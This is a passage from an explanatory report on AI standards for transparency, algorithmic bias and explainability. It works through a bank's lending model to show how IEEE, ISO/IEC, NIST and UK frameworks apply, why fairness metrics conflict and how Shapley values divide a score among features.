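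Adding up the levels would be a mistake because high levels for some groups can offset low levels for others. Using the highest level for each group, the bank's total is 11. Another lender could also reach 11 with level 2 for users, 5 for investigators, 4 for lawyers and 0 for the other two groups. Its records would be excellent, but its applicants would never learn that a computer had assessed them. An average has the same defect. It also treats the step from a manual to an interactive guide as equal to the step from the guide to a working explanation, even though the second step needed new research in 2021.

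Comparisons within a group are safer, at least where the levels are cumulative. If one lender's log is at level 4 for investigators and another's is at level 3, the first contains everything the standard requires of the second, plus the reasons for decisions. Comparisons between groups mean very little, because the same level can require different things. Level 2, for example, is a data log for investigators but an ethical risk assessment for lawyers.

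Under the draft, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so the bank could claim compliance once it had written a manual for its staff. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that a bare statement of compliance would be misleading, and want companies to report the result for every group. They also let each company decide which levels are adequate, guided by an ethical risk assessment. This is sensible for a standard that covers both toys and vehicles, but it lets a company set itself an easy target. The scale would constrain companies more if a regulator or a large customer chose the levels, for instance by requiring level 4 for investigators in any lending model.

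### Use since publication

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an assessment of a real product, such as a robot, a lending model or a large language model, against IEEE 7001, though companies may have used the standard privately. Academic work has tended to study the standard's text rather than apply it. For instance, *Standards, Frameworks, and Legislation for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transparency*, by Lund, Orhan and colleagues, compares it with another documentation framework. Winfield and colleagues had named application to real systems as one sign of success, along with offshoots for fields such as healthcare and autonomous vehicles.

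One possible reason is competition from other methods. IEEE's own CertifAIEd criteria for transparency (2022) form a separate certification scheme with up to three levels, and a company that wants a certificate may prefer it. Researchers have also continued to devise their own measures. *Evaluating Transparency in the Development of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a review of studies from January 2019 to July 2025, informed a method based on the documents and other artefacts a project produces.

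Two projects measure language models without using the IEEE levels. *LLM-FACETS* (2026) is an evaluation framework that starts from much the same premise as IEEE 7001, that different people need different information. An engineer may learn a great deal from the probabilities behind a model's words, but they are useless to a compliance officer who must certify that the model doesn't invent medical claims. The framework therefore offers several views of a model's output. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for the public sector, compares models by the extent and quality of what their providers disclose. This is closer to listing what an organisation should make public.

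### Listing what to disclose

The best-known predecessor of these lists is the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed in 2019. It is a short document that accompanies a trained model and describes its intended uses, its training and evaluation data, and its performance for different groups of people. BAIR, the AI research laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, compares such cards to blueprints and compares benchmarks and audits to reported test scores. In a card for the bank's model, the developers might warn that they trained it on personal loans and never tested it on mortgages, and they might give its error rates for younger and older applicants. Developers can write a card for almost any model, including one that nobody can explain.

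ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), the standard numbered 12792, provides a much longer list. It sorts information into four parts:

| Part | Some of the information it covers | What the bank might disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Labour practices, consumer needs, environmental effects | What borrowers need to know; the energy the system uses |
| System | Purposes, limitations, recommended and precluded uses, logging, risk management | That the system is for personal loans only, and what it records |
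| Model | Type of technology, input features, algorithm, computing costs, correctness | That it is a neural network, and which facts about applicants it uses |
| Dataset | Provenance, properties, biases, preparation, maintenance | Which years of loan records it learned from, and who is missing from them |

The taxonomy is modular, which helps when several companies contribute to a system. The software company could document the model, and the bank could refer to that document and add an account of how it uses the whole system. This would also show whether either had left something out.

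Including an item in the taxonomy does not oblige anyone to disclose it. The standard describes its elements as useful in at least some cases, and lets organisations weigh the costs and benefits of each. Source code may be proprietary, a contract may prevent a company from naming a dataset's funder, and publishing what data labellers earned may intrude on their privacy. ISO/IEC's 2024 draft had no separate clause on such limits. They are reasonable individually, but a reluctant bank could use them to defend almost any omission. The taxonomy is therefore more useful as a shared vocabulary, for example in a contract that specifies which items a supplier must provide. Readers also have to buy it: ISO/IEC charge 181 Swiss francs. (The European standard that will cover transparency under the AI Act is a separate document, still in draft.)

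The UK government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard gives public bodies a form for describing the algorithmic tools they use in decisions that affect the public. They publish the completed record on the government's website. *What is our new Algorithmic Transparency Standard?* (Data in Government, 2021) explains that a study had recommended two tiers of information. Tier 1 is a basic description for non-experts, and Tier 2 adds detail for civil society organisations, academics and the media. Like the IEEE groups, the tiers are based on different people needing different information, but they provide it in two versions of a document instead of through different features in the system.

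The template has changed several times. *Algorithmic Transparency Standard v1.1* (2021) required a description, which should cover how and why the organisation used the tool. The Responsible Tech Adoption Unit's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2024) announced a version that separated model and dataset information more clearly. By May 2025, according to *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2025), Tier 2 had eight sheets, and the government told organisations to complete every section.

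UKAuthority's *GDS updates Algorithmic Transparency Reporting Standard* reports that the standard became mandatory for central government in March 2024. It is only recommended for the rest of the public sector, according to the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*. The standard does not apply to private banks, but a department that used a model similar to a bank's to decide who received a benefit might have to publish a record. Departments are easy to compare because they all answer the same questions in the template, but their answers are useful only if they are honest and kept up to date.

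People may not want everything on these lists. Smith et al. (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, asked stakeholders what they wanted in a questionnaire about an AI system for policy work. Respondents could rank options including details of training data, independent audits, a "nutrition label" and a way to request a review of a harmful answer. They could also say they preferred just the answer.

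### NIST's draft for datasets and models

NIST is preparing the newest list as a "zero draft", a proposal that it develops with public comments and then hands to a standards body. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), the initial public draft, came out in July. NIST set a comment deadline of 16 September and plans a revised version. It will submit the finished text to the US committee that takes part in ISO/IEC's work on AI. The international subcommittee would then have to accept the project, and its members could still change the text substantially.

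The draft has a template for datasets with seven main fields and one for models with eight. The only compulsory field in each template identifies the dataset or model. Both templates recommend including governance, and the dataset template also recommends including composition and provenance. In the model template, intended use, training and evaluation are optional. The bank's supplier could therefore publish a page with only the model's name, version and release date, and claim that it conformed to the basic template. Even the UK's 2021 form required more, because it included a question about the tool's purpose.

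Amironesei and Dunietz kept the templates flexible to suit every kind of organisation, and provided "profiles" for stricter requirements. Anyone can write a profile for a particular sector or level of risk. A profile can make an optional field compulsory but cannot weaken a requirement. For example, a profile for lending could require error rates for each group of applicants. The draft includes a default profile that is more detailed than the templates. As with IEEE 7001, the draft's effect depends largely on who chooses the stricter option.

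The NIST draft focuses more on documentation quality than the IEEE levels do. It recommends that documentation be correct, easy to understand, up to date and easy to find, and discusses what happens when these aims conflict. For example, a longer document may answer more questions but be harder to read and keep current. But nearly all of this is advice, so a supplier could ignore it and still conform.

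The draft's narrow scope creates a further problem for the bank. NIST originally considered covering whole AI systems, but its *Extended Outline* (2025) proposed limiting the standard to datasets and models. CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports that the Center, a US advocacy group, responded by asking for clearer guidance on systems. The July draft still leaves systems out, on the grounds that practices for documenting them are less mature. It counts only a model's architecture and parameters as the model, which excludes the bank's cut-off score. The bank could raise the cut-off from 600 to 650, and so refuse many more people, without changing the model's documentation.

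## How do standards deal with algorithmic bias?

If the bank raised its cut-off score from 600 to 650, most of the extra refusals might fall on one group of applicants. Disclosure could reveal the difference, but the bank would still have to decide whether it was acceptable and what to do about it. IEEE 7003, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 12791 and the draft European standard prEN 18283 all concern that decision. The first two, which are finished, let the organisation decide how large a difference is acceptable. Caution about prescribing a limit is reasonable because common measures of fairness conflict mathematically.

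### How IEEE's aim changed

Ansgar Koene, of the Horizon institute at the University of Nottingham, and Paula Boddington, of the University of Oxford, came up with the idea for an IEEE standard on bias. *Algorithmic Bias* (Koene, 2017) describes it as part of a planned set of ethical design standards, alongside P7001 on transparency. UnBias, a Horizon research project, reported in a post titled *IEEE Standard for Algorithm Bias Considerations* (2017) that the working group had scheduled its first online meeting for 5 May 2017. Koene, Dowthwaite and Seth counted eleven IEEE standards on ethics then in development in *IEEE P7003 Standard for Algorithmic Bias Considerations*.

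The standard's original scope, as reproduced in AI Standards Hub's *Algorithmic Bias Considerations*, was to help users "certify how they worked to address and eliminate issues of negative ...". Negative bias included the use of overly subjective or uniform data, unlawful bias against protected groups, and inappropriate bias that harmed groups the law did not protect. According to StandICT.eu's *Algorithmic Bias Working Group*, the original purpose was to let the makers of an algorithm show users and regulators that they had followed best practice. Three years later, *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) still listed the project with much the same wording.

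IEEE (2025) describes the published standard more modestly, as a set of methods that people who create algorithms can use to "address issues of bias". The description omits the words "certify", "eliminate" and "negative", as well as the definition of negative bias and a reference to benchmarking procedures. It still includes elements such as criteria for choosing validation data and advice on preventing users from misreading a system's output, and the word "considerations" was always in the title.

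The working group's minutes explain most of these changes. According to IEEE (2022), members observed in September 2022 that the scope referred to specific methodologies, which they had been avoiding, and to certification, which they were not offering. Their draft had also grown from covering a system's creation to covering its whole life. IEEE (2022) recorded in October that a working group may cover less than its authorised scope but not more, so keeping the extra material required changing the scope.

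In June, members of the P7003 group discussed telling users that following P7003 would help them obtain a certificate under IEEE's existing, separate certification scheme, but would not guarantee it (IEEE, 2022). In November, the group approved a revision. Members removed "certification" because it is not a goal of standards, and left bias undefined to avoid limiting how people could use the document (IEEE, 2022).

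The minutes from June to November 2022 contain no reason for dropping "eliminate". One likely reason is that the working group did not regard all bias as bad. On its website, IEEE describes the goal as optimising "productive bias" and mitigating harmful bias. A lending model is useful only if it favours people who are likely to repay, so a bank that eliminated all bias would have to lend at random. Eliminating only harmful bias would require an agreed test for harm, and the group had chosen not to define even bias.

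The change made the standard more realistic but harder to enforce. In Horizon's announcement of the publication, Koene said the standard would provide accountability to show that algorithms were free of "issues of negative bias", but a record of how an organisation addressed bias can't show that.

Progress was slow, partly because the group struggled to get enough members to its calls. In November 2022 it was still looking for someone to rewrite the section on human factors. IEEE authorised the revised project in September 2023, approved the standard on 11 December 2024 and published it on 24 January 2025.

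### What an organisation does under IEEE 7003

The main output is the bias profile. DLA Piper's *Landmark AI framework sets new standard for tackling algorithmic bias* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes it as a record of how the organisation identified bias, assessed the risks and tried to reduce them. The bank would start the profile before building or buying its model and add to it at each later step.

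It would begin by identifying stakeholders, the people who influence the system and those it affects. For the bank, these include the software company, loan officers, the regulator and applicants. Applicants need to be divided into smaller groups, since a model may treat some much worse than others. In October 2022 the working group realised that its draft did not yet cover disability rights and decided to address them under stakeholder identification. At the bank, this might prompt someone to ask how the model scores an applicant who lives on disability benefits and has no employer.

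The bank would then assess the risks for each group and update the assessment as the system changed. If it wrongly refuses a loan, a person who would have repaid may have to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate. If it wrongly grants one, a person who can't repay may end up deeper in debt. A bank that counted only its own losses would overlook the harm to people it wrongly refused.

Next, the bank would check whether its data represent all stakeholders well enough, particularly marginalised groups, and document what it included and left out. Suppose only 400 of its 50,000 past loans went to people under 21. It could collect more data, restrict the model to older applicants or accept less reliable scores for those under 21. The bank should record in its profile which option it chose and why.

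Evaluation continues after launch because a model can become biased without anyone changing it. DLA Piper distinguishes data drift, where the data change, from concept drift, where the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes. If the bank starts advertising to students, its applicants become younger, which is data drift. If rents rise sharply, a tenant with the same income may no longer be able to afford the loan, which is concept drift. Either could affect one group more than another, so the bank should keep monitoring the model and retrain it when necessary. It should also explain the system's purpose, limits and acceptable uses in documents suited to each audience.

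IEEE 7003 does not appear to set a numerical threshold. Neither IEEE's abstract nor DLA Piper's summary mentions one, and the standard's drafters avoided specific methodologies, so a threshold would have been out of place. An auditor could therefore find that the bank's profile was complete without finding that its lending was fair.

### Three measures and 200 applicants

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for loans. In group A, 60 would repay and 40 would default. In group B, 40 would repay and 60 would default. In each group, the model approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would default. It approves 56 people from group A (48 who would repay and 8 who would default) and 44 from group B (32 who would repay and 12 who would default).

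The model has the same error rates in both groups. A good borrower has an 80% chance of approval in either group, and a bad borrower has a 20% chance. Audits of face-analysis software also compared error rates, by sex and skin type.

Group B has the lower approval rate. Dividing its 44% by the other group's 56% gives an impact ratio of 0.79, just below the 0.80 threshold of the four-fifths rule, a guideline that US federal agencies adopted for hiring in 1978. Under the rule, agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The rule is a rough screen, not a definition of discrimination, and it applies to lending only by analogy. One more approval in group B would raise the ratio to 0.80, and the model would pass. The 70% and 60% rates in the earlier example, for which ACM's principles had no test, give a ratio of 0.86 and would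 also pass.

Precision, the share of approved applicants who repay, supports a third conclusion. It is 86% in group A and 73% in group B, so a loan officer should trust an approval less for applicants from group B, and somebody might argue that the model is too lenient towards them.

The bank could try to equalise approval rates or precision by changing the cut-off for group B. If it leaves group A alone, the results might look like this:

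| Aim for group B | Good borrowers approved | Bad borrowers approved | Total approved | Impact ratio | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same error rates as group A | 32 of 40 (80%) | 12 of 60 (20%) | 44 | 0.79 | 73% |
| Same approval rate as group A | 36 of 40 (90%) | 20 of 60 (33%) | 56 | 1.00 | 64% |
| Same precision as group A | 24 of 40 (60%) | 4 of 60 (7%) | 28 | 0.50 | 86% |

If the bank equalizes approval rates, the gap in precision widens and 20 people from group B receive loans they can't repay. If it equalizes precision, group B's approvals halve relative to group A's, and the bank turns away 16 of group B's 40 good borrowers. In both cases the bank treats applicants differently because of their group, which discrimination law may forbid.

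### Why the measures conflict

A cleverer model would not remove the conflict. Let *p* be the share of good borrowers in a group (the base rate), *t* the share of good borrowers the model approves, and *f* the share of bad borrowers it approves. The group's approval rate is then:

approval rate = *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f* = *f* + *p*(*t* − *f*)

Equal error rates mean that *t* and *f* are the same in both groups. If the model approves good borrowers more often than bad ones, so that *t* is larger than *f*, the group with the higher base rate must have a higher approval rate. With the bank's figures, the approval rate is 0.2 + 0.6*p*, which gives 56% for group A and 44% for group B.

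Precision is easiest to see as odds, meaning the number of approved people who repay for each one who defaults:

odds of repayment among approved applicants = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *t*/*f*

The model multiplies each group's original odds by *t*/*f*, which is 4 here. Group A starts at 1.5 to 1 and ends at 6 to 1, a probability of 86%. Group B starts at about 0.67 to 1 and ends at about 2.67 to 1, a probability of 73%. Equal error rates therefore leave the ratio between the groups' odds unchanged.

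The extreme cases show that the three kinds of equality can't all hold when base rates differ. A perfect model approves every good borrower and no bad ones, so its error rates and precision are equal across groups. But it approves 60 people from group A and 40 from group B, an impact ratio of 0.67, which is further below four-fifths than the flawed model's ratio. A lottery has equal approval and error rates, but its precision is the base rate, 60% in group A and 40% in group B.

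Two papers made this kind of result well known. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) studied predictions of whether defendants would reoffend, and showed that an imperfect yes-or-no test with equal precision across groups can't also have equal error rates when base rates differ. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for scores. Its first condition is that a score means the same thing in each group, so that 70% of the people with a score of 70% repay. The other two are that people who repay have the same average score in both groups, and that people who don't repay do too. Except in special cases, such as perfect prediction, these conditions are compatible only if the base rates are equal.

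The base rates may reflect past unfairness. If group B has lower incomes because employers discriminated against it, a bank that equalizes error rates still carries that disadvantage into lending. The bank also never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid, so it can calculate impact ratios and precision directly but has to estimate error rates.

### Naming one metric, or none

A standard that named one metric would settle the conflict the same way for every user. A rule based on impact ratios would push the bank to approve more people from group B, including some who can't repay, or fewer from group A. The model would pass a rule based on error rates, and would still pass if the difference in base rates, and therefore in approvals, grew much larger. Which rule is better depends on why the base rates differ and who is harmed by each mistake. The answers vary between a lender,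 a hospital and an employer, so the IEEE group had good reason not to choose one metric for all of them.

A standard that names no metric creates a different problem, because the bank can wait for the results and report whichever measure looks best. Here it would publish its equal error rates, while a competitor with equal approval rates would publish those instead, and a customer could not tell which lender was fairer.

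Standards can still set thresholds, because the impossibility result concerns exact equality and real rules usually allow some tolerance. If the model approved one more good borrower from group B, it would meet the four-fifths rule while approving 82.5% of good borrowers in group B and 80% in group A. Most people would probably consider those error rates close enough, but the precision gap would still be about 12 percentage points. A standard could therefore limit two of the measures and require organisations to publish the third. It could also require them to publish all three without setting limits, much as New York City's bias audit law requires impact ratios for hiring tools but sets no pass mark.

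### ISO/IEC TS 12791: choose a limit in advance

ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024) takes an intermediate position. This technical specification covers machine-learning systems that sort cases into categories or predict a number, and the bank's model could do either. ISO and IEC published it in October, and CEN-CENELEC adopted it in November.

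ISO/IEC's final draft, from June 2024, sets no universal limit on error but requires organisations to set their own before they evaluate a system, and to justify it in writing. Criteria for the system's outputs must be quantitative and testable, and the organisation must document why it chose its metrics. If the system is more accurate for some groups than for others, the organisation must tell relevant stakeholders and explain the difference.

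This would stop the bank from choosing a measure after seeing the results, but the bank would still have a lot of freedom in choosing one beforehand. Suppose it decides that the model may refuse at most 25% of good borrowers in any group. The model refuses 20% in both groups, so it passes. If the bank had instead required an impact ratio of at least 0.8, the same model would have failed by one approval. Both criteria are quantitative, testable and easy to defend. Overall accuracy would not reveal a problem, since the model is right about 80 people in each group. If the bank had identified a risk of bias, it would have to consider differences in approvals and refusals between groups when choosing the model's inputs, but it would not have to eliminate those differences.

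The draft is more specific about data. Test data must be representative and separate from the training data, and the bank must measure data quality for each group at risk, which is difficult if it doesn't know who belongs to which group. In the draft's example of a credit-risk system, developers can leave gender out of the training data but keep it as separate metadata so that they can test for bias. If they deleted gender from every file, the model would look neutral, but no one could check whether, for instance, part-time work was acting as a proxy for gender.

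The bank's software supplier would have to disclose aspects of the system that can affect bias, such as its choice of algorithm and any unrepresentative sampling. It may withhold information for legal reasons, but must then disclose and justify how much it is withholding. The bank must also declare which stakeholders took part in its decisions, even if it consulted only its own managers, and those stakeholders must say whether they are satisfied with how the system operates.

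The draft lists several techniques for reducing bias. Developers can collect more data from under-represented groups or train a model for two objectives at once, such as accurate predictions and higher impact ratios. They can also train a second model to guess each applicant's group from the first model's predictions, and adjust the first until the second can no longer do so. They can use different models for different groups, though a lender should check with its lawyers first. The draft advises using several metrics, partly to prevent gaming. The arithmetic above still applies to all of these techniques, so training for higher impact ratios, for example, may widen the gap in precision.

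### prEN 18283: bias that nobody wanted

Work on the European draft, prEN 18283, has taken longer than planned. DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026) dates the start of the German project to November 2024. In January 2026, experts spent three days in Delft reviewing the draft alongside prEN 18284, a companion draft on dataset quality. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported in February that the committee was still making changes and aimed to send both drafts to the European Commission by 15 June, before the public enquiry. DIN lists an edition of prEN 18283 dated November 2026, but this may be a planned date, so it is unclear whether the enquiry has begun.

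The draft will define concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias. It covers bias in the data used to build or assess a system and bias from the algorithm's design. Its scope extends beyond classification and regression, to which the technical specification is limited.

DIN's summary describes the bias in scope as bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification", in the context of the AI Act. Some such limit is necessary, because a lender wants its model to favour people who repay. But the companies that write the specification also benefit from defining unwanted bias narrowly. The bank might specify that the model should rank applicants by expected repayment, then argue that the 12-point gap in approvals is intended. The reference to the AI Act should prevent companies from declaring unlawful discrimination to be intended, though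 it won't settle cases where the law is unclear.

The AI Act gives little help in choosing a metric. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) criticises it for mentioning unfair bias and discriminatory effects without specifying how to measure fairness. *It's complicated* (2025) adds that a standard can't necessarily go further than the law it supports. If a law required tests for discrimination in a system's input data but not in its outputs, companies that followed the standard might gain only "a false sense of safety". The bank could then show that its loan records represented both groups well without testing whether the model approved the groups at different rates. prEN 18283 also covers bias from the algorithm's design, so it might close that gap, depending on which measurements the final text requires.

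## What do standards count as an explanation?

Even if a model passes every test for group bias, the bank may still be unable to tell a refused applicant why it turned them down. Four documents deal directly with such reasons: the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 6254, a 2021 NIST report, an IEEE guide and an unfinished IEEE standard. The specification and the NIST report differ on whether an explanation has to describe how the model actually reached its decision.

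### Rationales and justifications

ISO and IEC began work on TS 6254 in February 2021 and published it in September 2025. In an earlier statement of purpose, reproduced in AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC CD TS 6254*, the overall goal of explainability was to improve the trustworthiness of AI systems. The goal in the published text is to evaluate trustworthiness, which is closer to DARPA's aim of appropriate trust. INCITS (2026), a US standards body for information technology, has adopted the specification unchanged.

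ISO/IEC (2025) define explainability as a property that lets a particular audience understand the reasons for a system's behaviour. A reason can be a rationale, which identifies causes that affected the decision, or a justification, which is information sufficient to choose that decision, whether or not that information affected it. An explanation is either of these expressed in a way that people can understand.

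Suppose the bank's neural network refused an applicant mainly because of their postcode, although their debts alone would have been enough. A letter citing the postcode would give a rationale, while one citing only the debts would give a justification, which still counts as an explanation under the specification. Under ACM's 2022 principles, the letter about debts would be an after-the-fact rationalisation. This matters because a postcode can be a proxy for ethnicity, and that letter would hide the postcode's role in the refusal.

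The specification also defines "behavioural accuracy" as how closely the outcomes an explanation implies match the system's actual decisions. If the rule "refuse anyone whose debt payments exceed 40% of income" reproduced 95 of the network's last 100 decisions, its behavioural accuracy would be high, even if the network never calculated that percentage.

One of the more useful definitions separates two meanings of "black box." A box is closed if people can obtain only its outputs, as with a secret scorecard whose rules would be intelligible if published. A box is opaque if the model doesn't hold its decision process in an intelligible form, so a published neural network is still opaque.

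### Who wants an explanation, and why

TS 6254 describes what people in different roles want from an explanation:

| Role | Objective | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Find and fix faults; decide whether to deploy the system | Discover that the model reads a missing income as zero |
| User | Judge how far to rely on the system; justify their own actions; learn about the subject | A loan officer decides whether to overrule an odd refusal |
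| Service provider | Demonstrate compliance with the law | Show the regulator how the model treats applications |
| Policy maker | Understand what explanation methods can and cannot do | Decide what a rule on lending can reasonably demand |
| End user, such as a loan applicant | Understand the decision and act on it | Learn what to change before applying again |

TS 6254 has separate entries for auditors, regulators, data suppliers and "AI subjects". It gives the loan applicant as an example of an end user, which at least makes the applicant's needs explicit. The IEEE transparency levels left it unclear whether a refused applicant was a user or a member of the public.

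For end users, however, the specification allows an explanation to put comprehension and control ahead of faithfulness to the system's inner workings. This helps applicants act on a refusal. But a bank that mentions only factors under the applicant's control would leave out the postcode, and the applicant would not know to challenge its use.

### A catalogue of methods

The specification classifies explanation methods by the need they serve, the form they take and their technical constraints. Needs include the audience's expertise and how complete and deep the explanation should be. The form can be numeric, visual, textual, structured, example-based or interactive. The constraints include whether a method works on any type of model and how much access to the model it requires. If the bank's supplier returned only a score for each application, the bank would have to choose a method that works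 from inputs and outputs alone.

The catalogue has four main groups of approaches, and also covers explanation of the data:

| Approach | Some of the methods | Possible use at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical analysis | Error analysis; ablation (removing a part and measuring the effect) | Retrain the model without job history and see which decisions change |
| Post hoc methods | Analysis of a finished model, for one decision (local) or in general (global) | List the factors that weighed most in one refusal |
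| Inherently interpretable components | Models that people can read | Use a scorecard |
| Architecture- and task-driven methods | Processing in several steps; producing a rationale as an extra output | Estimate spare income first, then score it, so that staff can check the intermediate figure |

TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025) describes approaches to explainability and gives guidance on where they apply. Its definitions, overview and account of users' objectives contain no "shall". The introduction presents the approaches as a list from which organisations can choose to comply with regulations, but any obligation has to come from the regulations. A bank could use the document to identify its options, but would still need another source to determine which explanation was good enough.

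An annex in the March draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) lists ways explanations can go wrong, including confirmation bias, over-interpretation, excessive persuasion and information overload. For example, a loan officer who already distrusts an applicant may focus on the one factor that supports a refusal, even if the method gave it little weight.

### NIST's four principles

Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, set out what a system should do if somebody intends or requires it to be explainable. They accept that some systems may not need explanations at all. Their report, numbered NIST IR 8312, is not a formal standard, but its principles make it easier to see how an explanation has failed:

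| Principle | What it asks of a system | How the bank could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Supply evidence or reasons for outputs, processes or both | The refusal letter gives no reason |
| Meaningful | Make the explanation understandable to the people it is for | The letter lists 40 numerical weights |
| Explanation accuracy | Correctly reflect the reason for the output, the system's process or both | The letter blames debts when the postcode decided the matter |
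| Knowledge limits | Operate only in the conditions the system was designed for, and with enough confidence | The model scores a business, although its developers trained it on individuals |

The explanation principle alone sets no standard of quality, so a false or unreadable reason would satisfy it. Accuracy is a separate principle, and it applies to the explanation, not the decision. If a bank truthfully reported that its model refused an applicant because their income was mistyped, the explanation would be accurate even though the decision was wrong.

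It can be hard to make an explanation both accurate and meaningful. A full account of the network may be accurate but useless to the applicant, and a clear one-sentence explanation may leave out most of what happened. Phillips and colleagues therefore allow the level of detail to vary with the audience. This concession is more limited than the one in TS 6254, because a short explanation still has to be true of the system.

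The final text is also less demanding than the draft. Nextgov's *NIST Releases Core Principles to Judge ‘Explainable AI’* (2020) reported that the draft called for reasons for all of a system's outputs. The 2021 version accepts reasons for "outputs and/or processes". Read literally, the 2021 wording would let the bank publish a general account of how its model works and never explain an individual refusal.

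Knowledge limits are the most unusual of the four, because they concern when a system should decline to answer. In NIST's example, a bird classifier given a picture of an apple should report that it found no bird. Similarly, the bank's model could send a loan officer any application that resembles nothing in its training data. Phillips and colleagues found little work on how to evaluate this ability, and they set no confidence threshold.

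"Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence" also compares its principles with how well people explain themselves. In experiments on "choice blindness", participants gave reasons for choices they had never made. Handing every loan application back to a human officer would therefore not guarantee accurate reasons, and the inaccurate ones might still be very convincing.

NIST does not appear to have revised the report. NIST's web page on explainability, *AI Research* (2020), lists the September 2021 text as the final version and carries a notice that the agency no longer updates the page. NIST had planned to develop a guide to measuring AI systems from this work, which might have supplied the missing tests.

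### IEEE's guide and its unfinished standard

IEEE 2894 began in a working group organised by WeBank, a Chinese online bank. China Daily reported that 21 institutions and companies, including Tencent and Huawei, joined the first meeting, and described the project as the first industry standard aimed specifically at the black box problem. The standard is a guide, so its advice is not binding. IEEE approved it in February 2024 and published it that August (IEEE, 2024).

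The 55-page guide covers the types of explanation method, when to use each one and how to evaluate them. According to the catalogue description of IEEE (2024), it focuses on healthcare and finance. It also proposes measures of a system's performance, including accuracy, resilience, security and privacy. These measures are broader than explanation quality, because a lending model can be secure and accurate even when the explanations of its decisions are misleading.

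IEEE P2976 would set requirements that a system must meet to be recognised as explainable, with separate classes for partially explainable systems and for fully or strongly explainable ones. None of the other three documents sets a threshold for calling a system explainable. If IEEE finishes the standard, a bank that claims to conform could no longer call its model explainable merely because it had installed an explanation tool.

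IEEE's standard for explainable AI is late. The working group expected to finish by July 2024, according to the original authorisation, *Standard for XAI* (2021). IEEE renewed the authorisation in November 2025 under a new title, and *Standard for Requirements and Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* still lists the project as active, with no published standard.

*A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) argues that existing standards are too high-level to specify what explanations a system should provide. Its scoresheet can be used by buyers to set requirements or by assessors to check a finished system. Researchers were still looking for a measurable definition of explainability in 2026, when *In Terms of Explainability* discussed a proposed one with parameters that could be adjusted to suit different systems.

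### Readable models and past cases

The simplest way to explain a model is to use one that people can read, such as a scorecard or a decision tree. In discussing whether such models are less accurate, Phillips and colleagues cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who recommends avoiding black boxes in high-stakes decisions unless nobody can build an equally accurate interpretable model. Under that rule, the bank would have to show that no interpretable model could match its neural network's accuracy before it started explaining the network.

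Examples are another kind of explanation. A method may select prototypes, which are typical members of a class, or estimate which training records most influenced a decision. The bank could show a loan officer the records of three past borrowers who resembled the applicant and defaulted. This is easy to understand, but it does not show which similarities mattered, and showing the applicant those records would breach the borrowers' privacy.

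Documents on explainability most often discuss two methods for opaque models: feature attribution and counterfactuals. Feature attribution gives each input, or feature, a number for its contribution to the output. One popular tool, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of an application and runs the model on them to get scores. It then fits a simple model to those scores and uses the simple model's weights as the explanation. Another tool, SHAP, uses the Shapley value.

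### Dividing a score between income and debt

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among its players. Here the players are the features and the winnings are the change in the model's output. Let *N* be the set of all *n* features, and let *v*(*S*) be the output when only the features in a subset *S* are known. The Shapley value of feature *i* is:

φ*ᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

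The sum runs over every subset *S* of *N* that excludes *i*, and |*S*| is the number of features in *S*. The formula gives the average change in the output when feature *i* is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the features one at a time.

Suppose the bank's model uses only income and debt. With neither known, the probability of approval is 0.50. It is 0.60 with income alone, 0.35 with debt alone and 0.40 with both. There are two possible orders:

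| Order | Change due to income | Change due to debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.60 − 0.50 = +0.10 | 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20 |
| Debt, then income | 0.40 − 0.35 = +0.05 | 0.35 − 0.50 = −0.15 |
| Average (Shapley value) | **+0.075** | **−0.175** |

The two values add up to −0.10, the difference between 0.50 and 0.40. Income helped this applicant, but debt hurt them more. Income adds 0.10 by itself but only 0.05 once the model has the debt figure. Averaging the two orders avoids the arbitrary answer that either would give alone.

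Only the Shapley value meets all four of these conditions for dividing a change in a model's output among its features. The shares add up to the total change, features with the same effect in every combination get equal shares, and a feature that never changes the output gets zero. The fourth condition is that if the output is the sum of two models' outputs, each feature's share is the sum of its shares in the two models.

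These conditions let the bank decide what "not known" means. A lending model usually needs a figure for every feature, so the software fills any gap with a default or with values from other applicants. If the bank compared this person with its approved customers, whose average might be 0.80, the Shapley values would add up to −0.40 instead of −0.10. Both sets of numbers would be correct for their own starting point, so a list of contributions means little unless the bank also discloses which comparison it used.

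The calculation also grows quickly as features are added. Two features have four subsets, ten have 1,024 and thirty have more than a billion, so software generally relies on shortcuts or estimates for models with many features.

### What would have to change

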